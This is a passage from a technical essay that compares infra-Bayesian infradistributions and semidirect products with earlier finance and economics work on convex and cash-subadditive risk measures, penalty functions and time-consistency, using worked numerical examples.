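Other payoff functions leave smaller gaps between h(f) and the expected payoff under this distribution. If the second state pays 2 instead of 1, h(f) is about 0.566 and the expected payoff is 0.538, so the gap is 0.028. If it pays 0.5, the gap is about 0.085. The largest gap is 0.111, so the distribution (0.731, 0.269) together with b ≈ 0.111 is a minimal point.

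The example also shows why a penalty function need not be unique. The distribution that puts all its weight on the first state has relative entropy log 2, or about 0.693. Murphy never picks it, whatever the payoffs, although Murphy's choice approaches it as the payoff in the second state grows. Raising its penalty to infinity would therefore leave h unchanged. The minimal penalty function still assigns it log 2, just as the closed set of a-measures still contains the limit point.

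### Beyond probability distributions

Acciaio and Penner give another formula for the minimal penalty, the supremum of E_Q[−f] over acceptable positions, those with ρ(f) ≤ 0. Under cash-additivity the two formulas agree, because any position becomes just acceptable when its holder adds ρ(f) in cash. Without it they can disagree, as in the earlier example where h(f) is the smaller of 2·E_μ[f] and 1. For the zero measure, the formula with acceptable positions gives a penalty of 0. But the pair (m, b) = (0, 0) values every payoff at 0, so including it would prevent h from ever being positive. The formula with ρ(f) inside the supremum gives the correct b, which is 1, the largest value that h takes.

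Finance had already extended this formula to some measures that are not probability distributions. Nicole El Karoui and Claudia Ravanelli introduced cash-subadditive risk measures in 2009, because future interest rates can be random or unknown and a sure amount tomorrow may then be worth less than the same amount today. Mastrogiacomo and Rosazza Gianin (2018), in *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures*, restate their representation theorem. It expresses ρ as a supremum over measures with total weight between 0 and 1, and its minimal penalty function is

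c(m) = sup over f of { m(−f) − ρ(f) }.

On the utility side this is β(m) again, for every λ up to 1. Ferrari, Laeven and colleagues (2026) prove in *Time-consistency of cash-subadditive risk measures* that this penalty is minimal, using the one-line argument above. They also note that under cash-additivity the penalty is infinite for any weight below 1, which restates in terms of penalties part of the earlier result that λ = 1.

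### Payoffs between 0 and 1

Now let the entropic h apply only to payoffs between 0 and 1. Payoffs in the two states then differ by at most 1, so (0.731, 0.269) is the most lopsided distribution that Murphy ever picks in that direction. The distribution (0.9, 0.1) lies beyond it. Its relative entropy is about 0.368, but with the smaller range of payoffs the supremum of h(f) − E_Q[f] is only 0.380 − 0.1 = 0.280. The pair with this distribution and b = 0.280 lies on the graph of the minimal penalty function for the restricted payoffs. It is not a minimal point, because it is a sum of two parts:

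| Part | Weight on first state | Weight on second state | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimal point | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 |
| sa-measure | 0.169 | −0.169 | 0.169 |
| sum | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.280 |

On payoffs up to 1, the negative weight can lower the value by at most 0.169, and b is large enough to offset that. Upper completion would therefore have added this pair anyway.

The two notions differ even for a fair coin. In the first technical post, the coin has a single minimal point, the distribution (0.5, 0.5) with b = 0. But its minimal penalty function is finite everywhere, and a distribution that gives heads probability q has a penalty of |q − 0.5|, its total variation distance from the fair coin. A penalty that is infinite everywhere except at the fair coin gives the same values for payoffs between 0 and 1. If payoffs can have any size, only this second penalty function gives the correct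 values, and the graph of the minimal penalty function is then just the single minimal point.

The same ambiguity arises in economics. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini prove in *Ambiguity Aversion, Robustness, and the Variational Representation of Preferences* (2006) that preferences determine the penalty function uniquely if utility is unbounded in at least one direction. If utility is bounded, several penalty functions can fit the same preferences, and the three economists single out the smallest. For the fair coin that would be |q − 0.5|, whereas Kosoy and Appel's minimal points correspond to the penalty that rules out every distribution except the fair one.

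Minimality in the first technical post is a notion from vector optimisation, which compares alternatives by many criteria at once. A point is efficient if no other point is at least as good by every criterion and better by one. Here Murphy has one criterion for each payoff function and prefers lower values. One can descend from a pair in many directions, so lowering b is no longer enough to reach a minimal point. Kosoy and Appel use Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to find one, and they suggest that there may be a way to avoid the full axiom.

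A method from vector optimisation avoids this and needs only compactness. Every nonzero sa-measure gives the constant payoff 0.5 a strictly positive value. For any payoff f with values in [0, 1], this value is the average of the sa-measure's values on f and 1 − f, neither of which can be negative. If the average is 0, both values are 0, and since this holds for every f, the sa-measure must be zero. Among the points of the set that lie below a given point, the method chooses one with the lowest value on the constant payoff 0.5. Such a point exists by compactness, because these points have bounded total weight. It is minimal, since subtracting a nonzero sa-measure would lower the value further. Replacing many criteria with one like this is called scalarisation.

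### The named classes and their counterparts

The follow-up post defines each class in the table below, usually by an equation for h, and translates the definition into a condition on the minimal points. The grades apply to these translations.

| Class | Condition on h | Minimal points | Closest earlier class | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | b = 0 | superlinear functionals | special case |
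| 1-Lipschitz | values never differ by more than the payoffs do | λ ≤ 1 | cash-subadditive measures with h(1) = 1 | special case |
| Cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1 | none with this definition; homogeneous cash-subadditive measures after a shift | special case |
| C-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c | λ = 1 | convex risk measures, variational preferences, concave niveloids | same theorem |
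| Crisp | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | λ = 1 and b = 0 | coherent risk measures, coherent lower previsions | same theorem |
| Sharp | lowest payoff on a compact set C | all distributions on C, with b = 0 | worst-case risk measures, vacuous lower previsions | same theorem |

The functional h is **homogeneous** exactly when b = 0 at every minimal point. If b = 0 at every minimal point, scaling f by a positive number scales every m(f), and so h(f), by the same number. Conversely, if h is homogeneous, scaling f also scales h(f) − m(f). The supremum of this difference over f, which is the lowest b for m, is then either 0 or infinite, so it is 0 for any measure in the set. The same argument in finance shows that the minimal penalty of a coherent risk measure takes only the values 0 and infinity.

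A coherent risk measure must be cash-additive as well as homogeneous. Normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1, so when b = 0 every λ is at least 1. For example, h(f) = min(E_μ[f], 2·E_μ[f]) is homogeneous but not cash-additive, because a sure gain of 1 is worth 1 while a sure loss of 1 counts as a loss of 2. In the follow-up post, Appel asks how to interpret a measure with total weight above 1. In this example the extra weight expresses an aversion to losses.

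If h is 1-Lipschitz, the earlier argument with ever larger sure losses gives λ ≤ 1, as the case L = 1. A monotone functional is 1-Lipschitz exactly when it is cash-subadditive. If f never exceeds f′ by more than d, then monotonicity and cash-subadditivity give h(f) ≤ h(f′ + d) ≤ h(f′) + d. The converse follows by comparing f with f + c.

The normalisation h(1) = 1 nevertheless excludes the simplest cash-subadditive measure, the discounted expectation, which Ferrari and colleagues use as an example. On the utility side it is e^(−rt)·E_μ[f] for an interest rate r and a delay t. At 5% for one year, a sure payment of 1 has value 0.951, so the discounted expectation is not an infradistribution. Kosoy and Appel normalise a functional by subtracting h(0) and dividing by h(1) − h(0). Here that means dividing by 0.951, which removes the discount and leaves the ordinary expectation.

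A 1-Lipschitz infradistribution can discount only sure gains above 1. For c between 0 and 1, concavity gives h(c) ≥ c and cash-subadditivity gives h(c) ≤ c, so h(c) = c. A similar argument shows that sure losses also keep their full value. The threshold is 1 only because of the normalisation, which makes the class an awkward model of interest rates.

**Cohomogeneous.** A search of the finance and economics literature found no class with this definition, but moving the zero point of the payoff scale to 1 turns it into the class of homogeneous functionals. Let g(f) = h(1 + f) − 1. Then h is cohomogeneous exactly when g is homogeneous. A pair (λμ, b) contributes λ·E_μ[f] + (λ + b − 1) to g, so its constant term changes from b to λ + b − 1. By the argument for homogeneous functionals, g is homogeneous exactly when this new constant is 0 at every minimal point, that is, when λ + b = 1 there.

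Since b cannot be negative, λ ≤ 1, so −g is a positively homogeneous member of El Karoui and Ravanelli's class. The condition h(0) = 0 becomes g(−1) = −1, so a sure loss of 1 counts in full. The same happens when the interest rate is unknown and might be zero. If the discount factor can be anything from 0.9 to 1, the worst case multiplies a sure gain by 0.9 and a sure loss by 1. A cohomogeneous h applies this kind of valuation to shortfalls from 1. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6 in one model, with λ = 1 and b = 0, and 0.3 in another, with λ = 0.8 and b = 0.2. For a bet that pays 1 on rain, the weighted expected shortfalls are 0.4 and 0.8·0.7 = 0.56. The larger one determines the value of the bet, which is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44.

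Kosoy and Appel interpret the missing weight 1 − λ as the probability that the experiment never starts and the agent receives 1 instead. El Karoui and Ravanelli's proof uses a similar device. According to Mastrogiacomo and Rosazza Gianin, it adds a dimension that turns a cash-subadditive measure into a cash-additive one, so that the older representation theorem applies. In the cohomogeneous case, the whole set becomes an ordinary credal set if we add one state that has the weight 1 − λ and in which the agent always receives 1.

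If λ = 1 at every minimal point, then h is C-additive, meaning that adding a constant c to f adds c to its value. The converse follows from the previous section's argument that λ must be 1 if h(c) = c for every c. On payoffs between 0 and 1, however, h(c) = c is a weaker condition than C-additivity. For example, with two states, let h(f) be the smaller of f₁ and (f₂ + 1)/2. Then h(c) = c for every c from 0 to 1, but adding 0.2 to both payoffs in (0.6, 0) raises their value only from 0.5 to 0.6.

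This class has the most predecessors. It includes the convex risk measures of Föllmer and Schied and the functionals behind the variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini. Their proof uses the theory of niveloids, functionals that are monotone and satisfy h(f + c) = h(f) + c, which Szymon Dolecki and Gabriele Greco named in the 1990s. The economists' corresponding axiom says that if two acts are each mixed with the same sure outcome in the same fixed proportions, replacing that outcome with another never reverses the preference between the mixtures. Allowing the proportions to vary too gives the stronger axiom of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which leads to a credal set without penalties.

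The difference affects how an agent bets. Suppose an agent can stake any amount t at even odds on an event. With a crisp belief, the value of the bet is proportional to t, so the agent should stake either nothing or as much as possible, as Kosoy points out. With the entropic functional and a probability of 0.6 for the event, the value is −log(0.6·e^(−t) + 0.4·e^t), which is highest at a stake of about 0.20 and well below zero at a stake of 1.

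A **crisp** infradistribution is both homogeneous and C-additive, so b = 0 and λ = 1. Any two of the conditions b = 0, λ = 1 and λ + b = 1 imply the third. Homogeneity and the 1-Lipschitz condition also suffice for crispness, because the Lipschitz condition gives λ ≤ 1 and normalisation then gives λ ≥ 1. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley calls the corresponding functionals coherent lower previsions and interprets their value for each gamble as the highest price someone is willing to pay for it. His theory covers all bounded gambles and allows finitely additive probabilities, while Kosoy and Appel restrict payoffs to continuous functions and the distributions to a compact set.

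The credal set of a sharp infradistribution contains all distributions on a set C of outcomes, so its lowest expected payoff is the lowest payoff on C, attained by a point mass at the worst outcome. Walley calls such a belief vacuous because it states only that the outcome lies in C. Sharp infradistributions are extreme among the crisp ones, meaning that none is a proper mixture of two different crisp beliefs. A point mass is never a proper mixture of other distributions, so both credal sets in such a mixture would have to contain every point mass on C. Neither set could contain a distribution that gives weight to outcomes outside C, so both would equal the set of all distributions on C.

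### Had earlier work stopped at the crisp case?

Kosoy and Appel write that researchers in imprecise probability have studied crisp infradistributions extensively, and they name Walley's lower previsions and Shige Peng's nonlinear expectations as counterparts. They name no earlier counterparts for the other classes. Contrary to what this suggests, some of the earlier literature went beyond credal sets, though Walley's coherent lower previsions did not.

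Convex risk measures already went further. The journal received Föllmer and Schied's manuscript in December 2000, almost twenty years before the first infra-Bayesian post. Variational preferences followed in economics in 2006. Even Peng's terminology is broader than Kosoy and Appel suggest. His sublinear expectations match the crisp class after a change of sign. But he requires only that a nonlinear expectation be monotone and give constants their correct value.

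One could reply that finance and economics are not imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* defines the field broadly, as models of belief that depart in one way or another from standard probability theory. But the crisp case was not the limit even on a narrow definition. Renato Pelessoni and Paolo Vicig, working directly in Walley's tradition, published *Convex Imprecise Previsions* in 2003. Walley's coherence condition tests prices against combinations of bets with any non-negative stakes. Pelessoni and Vicig require the stakes on one side to add up to the stake on the other, which removes positive homogeneity. Their convex lower previsions are lower envelopes of expectations plus constants, so they have the form

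h(f) = inf over Q of { E_Q[f] + α(Q) }.

A convex lower prevision h is called centred if h(0) = 0. Up to the technical conditions on payoffs and continuity, a centred convex lower prevision is a C-additive infradistribution.

Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, reports another departure from credal sets, in which researchers simplified inference by no longer treating sets of probabilities as fundamental. This changes the theory's starting point but doesn't add penalties or change λ, so it is weaker evidence against Kosoy and Appel than Pelessoni and Vicig's work is.

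Even the example that first led Kosoy and Appel to a-measures can be expressed with penalties alone. After the coin lands heads, the agent has λ = 0.5 in both environments, with b = 0.5 for COPY and b = 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Their normalisation subtracts 0.25 from each b, then divides every λ and b by 0.5. Both environments then have λ = 1, and COPY has a penalty of 0.5 while REVERSE HEADS has none. This is a C-additive belief, of a kind already used in finance and economics. Different values of λ are needed when the observation has different probabilities in different environments, because normalisation divides every λ by the same number and so cannot make unequal values equal.

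## Is the semidirect product a nested risk mapping?

For cash-additive beliefs, the semidirect product and the nested risk mapping are the same construction with opposite signs. Kosoy and Appel use the semidirect product to join a belief about x with a belief about y given x. Researchers in finance build multi-period risk measures the same way, by applying one-period measures from the last period backwards, and by 2006 they had worked out how the penalties combine. For the case where λ may fall below 1, the infra-Bayesian follow-up post of 16 December 2020 contains most of a formula that researchers in finance reached only in November 2026.

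### Valuing the second stage first

Let h be an infradistribution on a space X, and let K assign to each x an infradistribution K(x) on a space Y. The semidirect product h⋉K is an infradistribution on pairs (x, y), with

(h⋉K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x,·))).

Here f(x,·) is the payoff as a function of y for a fixed x. For each x, K(x) assigns this payoff a value. These values form a new payoff that depends only on x, and h assigns a value to that payoff.

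Suppose the forecaster puts the chance of rain today between 0.3 and 0.6, and gives the same range for tomorrow whatever happens today. A bet pays 1 if exactly one of the two days is wet. If today is wet, the bet pays only if tomorrow is dry, so its worst-case value is 0.4. If today is dry, it pays only if tomorrow is wet, so its worst-case value is 0.3. This morning the bet is therefore worth as much as one that pays 0.4 if today is wet and 0.3 if it is dry. The worst case for that bet is a 0.3 chance of rain today, which gives a value of 0.3·0.4 + 0.7·0.3 = 0.33. Murphy sets tomorrow's chance of rain after seeing today's weather, choosing 0.6 if today was wet and 0.3 if it was dry.

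The definition makes sense only if K(x)(f(x,·)) is a bounded continuous function of x, since h is defined only on such functions. Kosoy and Appel therefore require K to be an infrakernel, which means that all the K(x) share one Lipschitz bound, K(x)(f) is continuous in x for each f, and the K(x) for x in any compact set share their compact almost-supports.

### The recursion in finance

A dynamic risk measure is a sequence ρ₀, ρ₁, … in which ρ_t assesses a position with the information available at time t. Strong time-consistency means that two positions with the same risk tomorrow, whatever happens by then, have the same risk today. Föllmer and Penner (2006), in *Convex risk measures and the dynamics of their penalty functions*, show that under cash-additivity this amounts to the recursion

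ρ_s(f) = ρ_s(−ρ_u(f)) for s before u.

At time u, −ρ_u(f) is a known amount, so its risk is ρ_u(f), the same as that of f. Time-consistency then gives ρ_s(−ρ_u(f)) = ρ_s(f). Föllmer and Penner credit the one-step version of this result to Detlefsen and Scandolo. They credit Artzner and colleagues with reading the recursion as a form of Bellman's principle, the basic rule of dynamic programming.

To find the semidirect product in the recursion, let x become known at time 1 and y at time 2, and switch to the utility side. The recursion is now h₀(f) = h₀(h₁(f)). Monotonicity and cash-additivity imply that the value of h₁(f) at x depends only on the payoffs that are still possible given x, so h₁ consists of one functional K(x) for each x. Write h for h₀ restricted to payoffs that depend on x alone. Then the recursion becomes

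h₀(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f(x,·))),

which is the definition of h⋉K.

The converse also holds. Let h and every K(x) be C-additive, and let h₀ = h⋉K. A payoff g that depends only on x is a sure amount at the second stage, so K(x) returns g(x) and h₀(g) = h(g). Taking g(x) = K(x)(f(x,·)) gives the recursion.

Ruszczyński and Shapiro's *Conditional Risk Mappings* (2006) starts from one-period pieces, as Kosoy and Appel do. A conditional risk mapping turns a payoff that depends on later events into one that depends only on earlier events. It is monotone and convex, and it leaves unchanged any amount already known at the earlier stage. Composing these mappings gives a nested risk mapping, for which Ruszczyński and Shapiro derive dynamic programming equations.

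The two constructions therefore match for C-additive beliefs, apart from the usual technical choices. The finance construction uses a reference probability, so ρ_t(f) only has to be measurable. Kosoy and Appel don't use one, and instead require K to vary continuously.

### Projections and longer chains

By Proposition 20 of the follow-up post, if every K(x) is C-additive, projecting h⋉K back to X gives h again. For example, adding beliefs about tomorrow's weather doesn't change the value of a bet on today's. The proof uses the same step as above, that K(x) returns g(x) unchanged. This step fails if every K(x) has the form of the earlier example, the smaller of 2·E_μ[f] and 1, because the second stage then doubles small payoffs that are already certain before h is applied.

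By Proposition 21, taking the semidirect product of h with the kernels K₀, K₁, …, K_m one at a time gives the same result as first combining the kernels into one and then taking the product of h with that kernel. This doesn't require C-additivity, because both sides are the same nested expression, with h outermost and K_m innermost. In finance, Föllmer and Penner likewise derive the recursion over any number of periods from its one-step version by induction.

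C-additivity matters again when the chain is infinite. For a payoff f that depends on an infinite sequence of outcomes, Kosoy and Appel first choose a compact set of outcomes for each stage. They then define f_n as the worst value f can take, given the first n outcomes, if all later outcomes lie in these sets. The infinite product's value for f is the limit of the finite products' values for f_n as n grows. By Proposition 22, if all the kernels are C-additive, the limit exists and does not depend on the choice of compact sets. By Proposition 23, projecting the infinite product back to any finite number of stages gives the finite product.

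Without C-additivity, each further stage can change the value of an amount that was already settled. Suppose every stage has a single outcome and the kernel t ↦ min(2t, 1). A sure loss of 0.01 then counts as a loss of 0.02 after one stage and 10.24 after ten, and the values have no finite limit. With λ ≤ 1, the values can converge while the projection property still fails. For example, if the kernel leaves amounts up to 1 unchanged and turns a larger t into (1 + t)/2, a sure gain of 5 is worth 3 after one stage, then 2, then 1.5, and 1 in the limit. Kosoy and Appel prove that C-additivity is sufficient for the infinite product and leave open whether it is necessary.

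Föllmer and Penner instead start with a time-consistent sequence of risk measures for the whole infinite future and ask whether the capital it requires eventually covers the actual loss. The capital does so exactly when, for every model with a finite initial penalty, the penalties over finite horizons add up to the initial penalty in the limit.

They also give a counterexample in which the outcome is a number in the unit interval and one learns its binary digits one at a time. Let A be a set of positive probability whose complement has positive probability in every interval that finitely many digits can determine. At every date, the supervisor accepts any position that loses at most 1 on A and nothing elsewhere. After any finite number of digits, the number may still lie outside A, so a position that loses 1 on A never requires capital, although its holder eventually loses 1 if the number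 is in A.

Infra-Bayesian payoffs must be continuous, which limits generality elsewhere but prevents this problem, because a loss of 1 on A is not a continuous function of the digits. For a continuous payoff, the supervisor's rule reduces to the lowest possible payoff, since every interval contains points outside A with almost the same payoff. That rule has no penalties, so none can remain uncounted at infinity.

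### Why the direct product depends on order

The direct product h₁×h₂ is the semidirect product in which K(x) = h₂ for every x. Murphy has the same options at the second stage whatever x is, but can still choose among them after seeing x.

Let h₁ be the belief that a coin is fair and h₂ complete ignorance about whether a second coin will land heads or tails. A bet pays 1 if the coins match. In h₁×h₂ the fair coin lands first and Murphy makes the second coin differ, so the bet is worth 0. In h₂×h₁ Murphy sets the unknown coin first and the fair coin matches it half the time, so the bet is worth 0.5. The order matters even though both beliefs are crisp, and hence C-additive. C-additivity ensures only that projecting the product to either coordinate gives back the original belief (Proposition 26).

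The order of the factors in a direct product makes no difference for two ordinary probability distributions, by Fubini's theorem on exchanging integrals. It does matter for infradistributions, and Kosoy and Appel have to point this out because their notation resembles that of an ordinary product. The question hardly comes up in finance, since the periods already have an order. The direct product is still associative, so the parentheses can go anywhere in a product of three or more beliefs.

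### From the set form to the cocycle property

Murphy's choices in the semidirect product are easiest to follow with finitely many x. Murphy first picks a pair (m, b) from the set of h. For each x, Murphy also picks a pair (n_x, c_x) from the set of K(x). The value of f is then

Σ_x m(x)·[n_x(f(x,·)) + c_x] + b.

This is the value that a single a-measure on X×Y gives to f. Its measure assigns the weight m(x)·n_x(y) to the pair (x, y), and its constant is

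b + Σ_x m(x)·c_x.

By Proposition 24, the infimum over all such a-measures is (h⋉K)(f). On larger spaces the sums become integrals, and Murphy's choice of (n_x, c_x) must be a bounded measurable function of x.

Now let h and every K(x) be C-additive, so that m and each n_x are probability distributions. Their product is a joint distribution Q, which determines both. The marginal of Q on X is m, and the conditional distribution of y given x is n_x, wherever x has positive probability. The lowest constant for Q is therefore the lowest b for the marginal plus the expected value of the lowest c_x for the conditional distributions. Write α for the minimal penalty of the product, α₁ for that of h and α₂ for that of K(x). Then

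α(Q) = α₁(Q_X) + E_Q[α₂(Q(·|x))].

In finance, this is called the cocycle property. According to Mastrogiacomo and Rosazza Gianin, Bion-Nadal established its link to time-consistency in continuous time, and Föllmer and Penner did so in discrete time. Föllmer and Penner prove that the property is equivalent to time-consistency for risk measures continuous from above, provided that some model with the same null events as the reference probability has a finite initial penalty.

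One can also derive the formula from the definition of the minimal penalty as the supremum of h(f) − E_Q[f], now with h⋉K in place of h. Let g(x) = K(x)(f(x,·)). The difference (h⋉K)(f) − E_Q[f] is the sum of two parts:

- the first-stage difference h(g) − E_Q[g];
- the expected second-stage difference between g(x) and the conditional expectation of f given x.

Adding an amount c(x) to all payoffs that follow x raises g(x) by c(x) and leaves the second part unchanged. One can therefore choose g freely while making the second part as large as possible, so the supremum of the sum is the sum of the suprema. Föllmer and Penner apply the same idea to acceptable positions. Every position acceptable today is the sum of one that is acceptable today and settles at the intermediate date, and one that will be acceptable at that date. Both arguments depend on cash-additivity, because without it adding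 c(x) would also change the second part.

Applying the formula repeatedly shows that a model's penalty over many periods is the expected sum of its one-period penalties. At time t, the guarantee that a penalty gives under a true model Q becomes h_t(f) − α_t(Q). Föllmer and Penner also prove that time-consistency holds exactly when this amount never falls on average under Q as information arrives, for every f and every Q with a finite initial penalty and the same null events as the reference probability. This reading of the semidirect product is useful for a learning agent because it means that observation does not lower the guarantee on average.

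### Rectangular credal sets and the chain rule for entropy

For crisp beliefs, every penalty is 0 or infinite, and the cocycle property becomes a condition on credal sets. The credal set of h⋉K contains every joint distribution that combines a first-stage distribution from the credal set of h with conditional distributions from the credal sets of K(x), chosen independently for each x. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider called credal sets of this form rectangular in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), where they derive recursive worst-case preferences from axioms. In finance, the same condition is called m-stability. Föllmer and Penner express it through pasting, which follows one distribution up to some date, then continues with a second if some event has happened by then and with a third if not. The coherent case of their theorem is the equivalence of stability and time-consistency.

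Rectangularity is a real restriction. Consider a forecaster who believes that rain has the same chance p on both days and is independent from one day to the next, but knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Exactly one day is wet with probability 2p(1−p), which is at least 0.42, reached at p = 0.3. The semidirect product gave the same bet only 0.33, because it lets Murphy choose the second day's chance after seeing the first day's weather. The recursion holds for this forecaster only if the credal set is enlarged with distributions that the forecaster rejects. So some infradistributions on X×Y are not semidirect products, and Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that they cannot split an arbitrary one into h and K. Their infra-disintegration theorem concerns updates of beliefs that already have this form.

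With the entropic functional from the previous section, the cocycle property is the chain rule for relative entropy. For example, let the reference model consist of two independent fair coins. In an alternative model Q, the first coin lands heads with probability 0.9. The second coin stays fair after heads, but lands heads with probability 0.8 after tails. The relative entropy is about 0.368 for the first coin. For the second, it is 0 after heads and about 0.193 after tails. Since tails has probability 0.1 under Q, the total is 0.368 + 0.1·0.193 ≈ 0.387. Computing the relative entropy directly from the four joint probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.08 and 0.02, with 0.25 each under the reference model, gives the same result.

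On the value side, the recursion holds because the logarithm of the second stage cancels the exponential of the first:

−log E[exp(log E[e^(−f) | x])] = −log E[e^(−f)].

The cancellation requires the same risk aversion γ at both stages. If γ is 1 at the first stage and 2 at the second, the product still evaluates the second stage first, but its penalty for Q is 0.368 + 0.019/2 ≈ 0.378, which is no longer a fixed multiple of the relative entropy of the joint distribution.

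### When total weight can fall below 1

A joint probability distribution splits into a marginal and conditional distributions in essentially one way. A sub-probability, a measure of total weight at most 1, does not, because the missing weight may have gone at either stage. The simplest case has a single outcome at each stage, so that a measure is just a number λ. Let λ lie between 1/2 and 1 at both stages, and let the charge b be 1 − λ at the first stage and 2(1 − λ) at the second. A total factor of 1/2 can then arise in many ways, among them these:

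| λ at stage one | λ at stage two | Charge at stage one | Charge at stage two, times λ from stage one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the set form, Murphy can choose any of these pairs. They all have the same λ, so only the one with the lowest constant matters, and the minimal penalty for a total factor of 1/2 is 1/2.

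Computing the functionals confirms this. The first stage maps t to the lowest value of λt + 1 − λ, which is t up to 1 and (1 + t)/2 above it. The second stage leaves t unchanged up to 2 and maps larger t to 1 + t/2. The product is therefore t up to 1, (1 + t)/2 between 1 and 2, and 1 + t/4 above 2. The line t/2 + 1/2 coincides with it between 1 and 2 and lies above it elsewhere, so no smaller constant is possible.

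Reversing the stages changes the result. When the stage with the larger charge comes first, the total charge for a factor of 1/2 is lowest if the whole factor is taken at stage two. A sure gain of 4 is worth 2 in the original order and 2.25 in the reversed one. So without C-additivity, a direct product can depend on the order of the stages even when neither stage involves uncertainty about outcomes.

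In general, let M be a measure on X×Y, let β be the lowest constant for M in the product, and let β₁ and β₂ be the lowest constants for h and K(x). For finitely many x, the set form gives

β(M) = inf over all splits M = m⋉n of { β₁(m) + Σ_x m(x)·β₂(n_x) },

where m⋉n is the measure with weights m(x)·n_x(y). Ferrari and colleagues call the corresponding statement about risk measures the infimal cocycle property. Their paper, dated 25 November 2026, proves that it is equivalent to time-consistency for convex cash-subadditive measures, those with λ ≤ 1.

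### How finance reached the formula

Finance had part of the answer five years before the follow-up post. Mastrogiacomo and Rosazza Gianin, whose paper first appeared in December 2015, described each dual variable by a probability distribution Q and a discount factor D. Their generalised cocycle condition is

c_{s,u}(DQ) = c_{s,t}(DQ) + E_Q[D_{s,t}·c_{t,u}(DQ)],

where c is the penalty, s, t and u are successive dates, and the expectation uses the information available at s. The discount to the intermediate date multiplies the second penalty, just as m(x) multiplies β₂ in the set form. They prove that this condition, together with assumptions about combining models and discount factors, is sufficient for time-consistency. They say plainly that they have no full characterisation. The obstacle is that D and Q prescribe one split in advance, and a time-consistent measure may require another.

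Discounting at a fixed interest rate shows how the wrong split can fail. If money loses 5% of its value each year, the only factor allowed in each year is 0.95, and the factor for two years is 0.95·0.95 = 0.9025. Splitting this into 0.9025 for the first year and 1 for the second has an infinite penalty, although the measure is time-consistent and the correct split, 0.95 for each year, has zero penalty.

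Ferrari and colleagues also work out a case in which the best split is less obvious. A short-term interest rate r incurs a penalty of r²/(2θ) per unit of time, where θ measures tolerance of high rates. Suppose θ = 1, the total discount factor is 1/4 over two periods of length 1, and no upper limit on the rate interferes. Taking the whole discount in the first period gives a total penalty of 0.5. A constant rate, with a factor of 1/2 in each period, gives about 0.260. The best split has a factor of 0.5625 in the first period and about 0.444 in the second, and gives 0.25. It postpones some of the discount because the second period's penalty is multiplied by the discount factor from the first.

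When λ can differ from 1, a risk measure can preserve rankings between dates without satisfying the recursion. These two forms of time-consistency are equivalent under cash-additivity. Mastrogiacomo and Rosazza Gianin consider a measure that divides the expected shortfall below zero by a number greater than 1, say 1.25. A sure loss of 1 then has risk 0.8 when assessed directly from any earlier date, but 0.8·0.8 = 0.64 when assessed through an intermediate date. The recursion therefore fails, although the measure never reverses the ranking of two positions between dates. Ferrari and colleagues therefore index each measure by its starting date and its maturity, and write the recursion as ρ_{s,t}(f) = ρ_{s,u}(−ρ_{u,t}(f)). The semidirect product also keeps the stages separate, since h, K and h⋉K are three different objects.

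### What Proposition 24 leaves unproved

Kosoy and Appel state the set form only up to closure, convex hull and upper completion. These operations do not affect the computation of h⋉K, but they could matter for the formula for β(M), which concerns the completed set.

Taking the convex hull and upper completion adds nothing. A mixture of two of Murphy's options is also one of his options: its first stage is a mixture of the two pairs (m, b), and its second stage at each x mixes the two second-stage pairs in proportion to the weight that each option gives to x. Murphy can also always raise the constant, because the set of h already permits a larger b. The closure is harder to handle, because a sequence of splits with ever lower penalties might have a limit that is not a split. The minimal penalty would then lie below the infimum in the formula.

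Most of Ferrari and colleagues' proof deals with this difficulty. The easier step shows that two successive measures combine into a worst case whose penalty is the infimum over splits, which is Proposition 24 with the sign changed. This makes the infimum a valid penalty but not yet the minimal one. To prove that it is minimal, they write the expected minimal penalty as a supremum over positions of an infimum over first-period measures. Continuity from below makes the relevant sets of first-period measures compact. A minimax theorem of Ky Fan then lets them exchange the supremum and the infimum for positions up to a given size, and they let that size grow. They conclude that some split attains the infimum. For bounded positions they assume continuity from below. For the larger spaces of positions with a finite p-th moment, they don't need this assumption because the extended Namioka–Klee theorem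 gives the continuity.

The follow-up post contains neither the equivalence nor the attainment, but both follow quickly from its results when there are finitely many x. The Lipschitz condition and compact almost-support confine the measures to compact sets, so any sequence of splits whose total measures converge to M has a subsequence in which m and each n_x also converge. Their limits form a split of M. Where m(x) tends to 0, a positive charge may remain in the limit, but Murphy does at least as well without it. The set is therefore closed and the infimum is attained. The equivalence then follows immediately from the duality theorem, because two infradistributions with the same lowest constants are equal. With infinitely many x, one also has to show that the limit contains a suitable second-stage choice for almost every x. Proposition 24 takes the closure instead of proving this.

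Neither result is a special case of the other. Kosoy and Appel allow λ above 1 and need no reference probability, while Ferrari and colleagues treat every pair of dates in continuous time and prove the equivalence in full. Ferrari and colleagues cite no infra-Bayesian work, although the set form appeared in that literature almost six years earlier.

When there are finitely many x, a result from convex analysis is older than both. The semidirect product applies an increasing concave function h to several concave functions K(x). A general formula gives the conjugate of such a composition as an infimum over non-negative weights, one for each inner function. Jean-Baptiste Hiriart-Urruty published a short proof of it in 2006. Here the weights are the numbers m(x). Because each K(x) depends only on its own part of the payoff, the general formula reduces to the infimum over splits, so the infra-Bayesian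 formula is a special case of it. For infinite spaces with λ below 1, the search found no complete counterpart from before December 2020.

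## Which other infra-Bayesian theorems have earlier counterparts?

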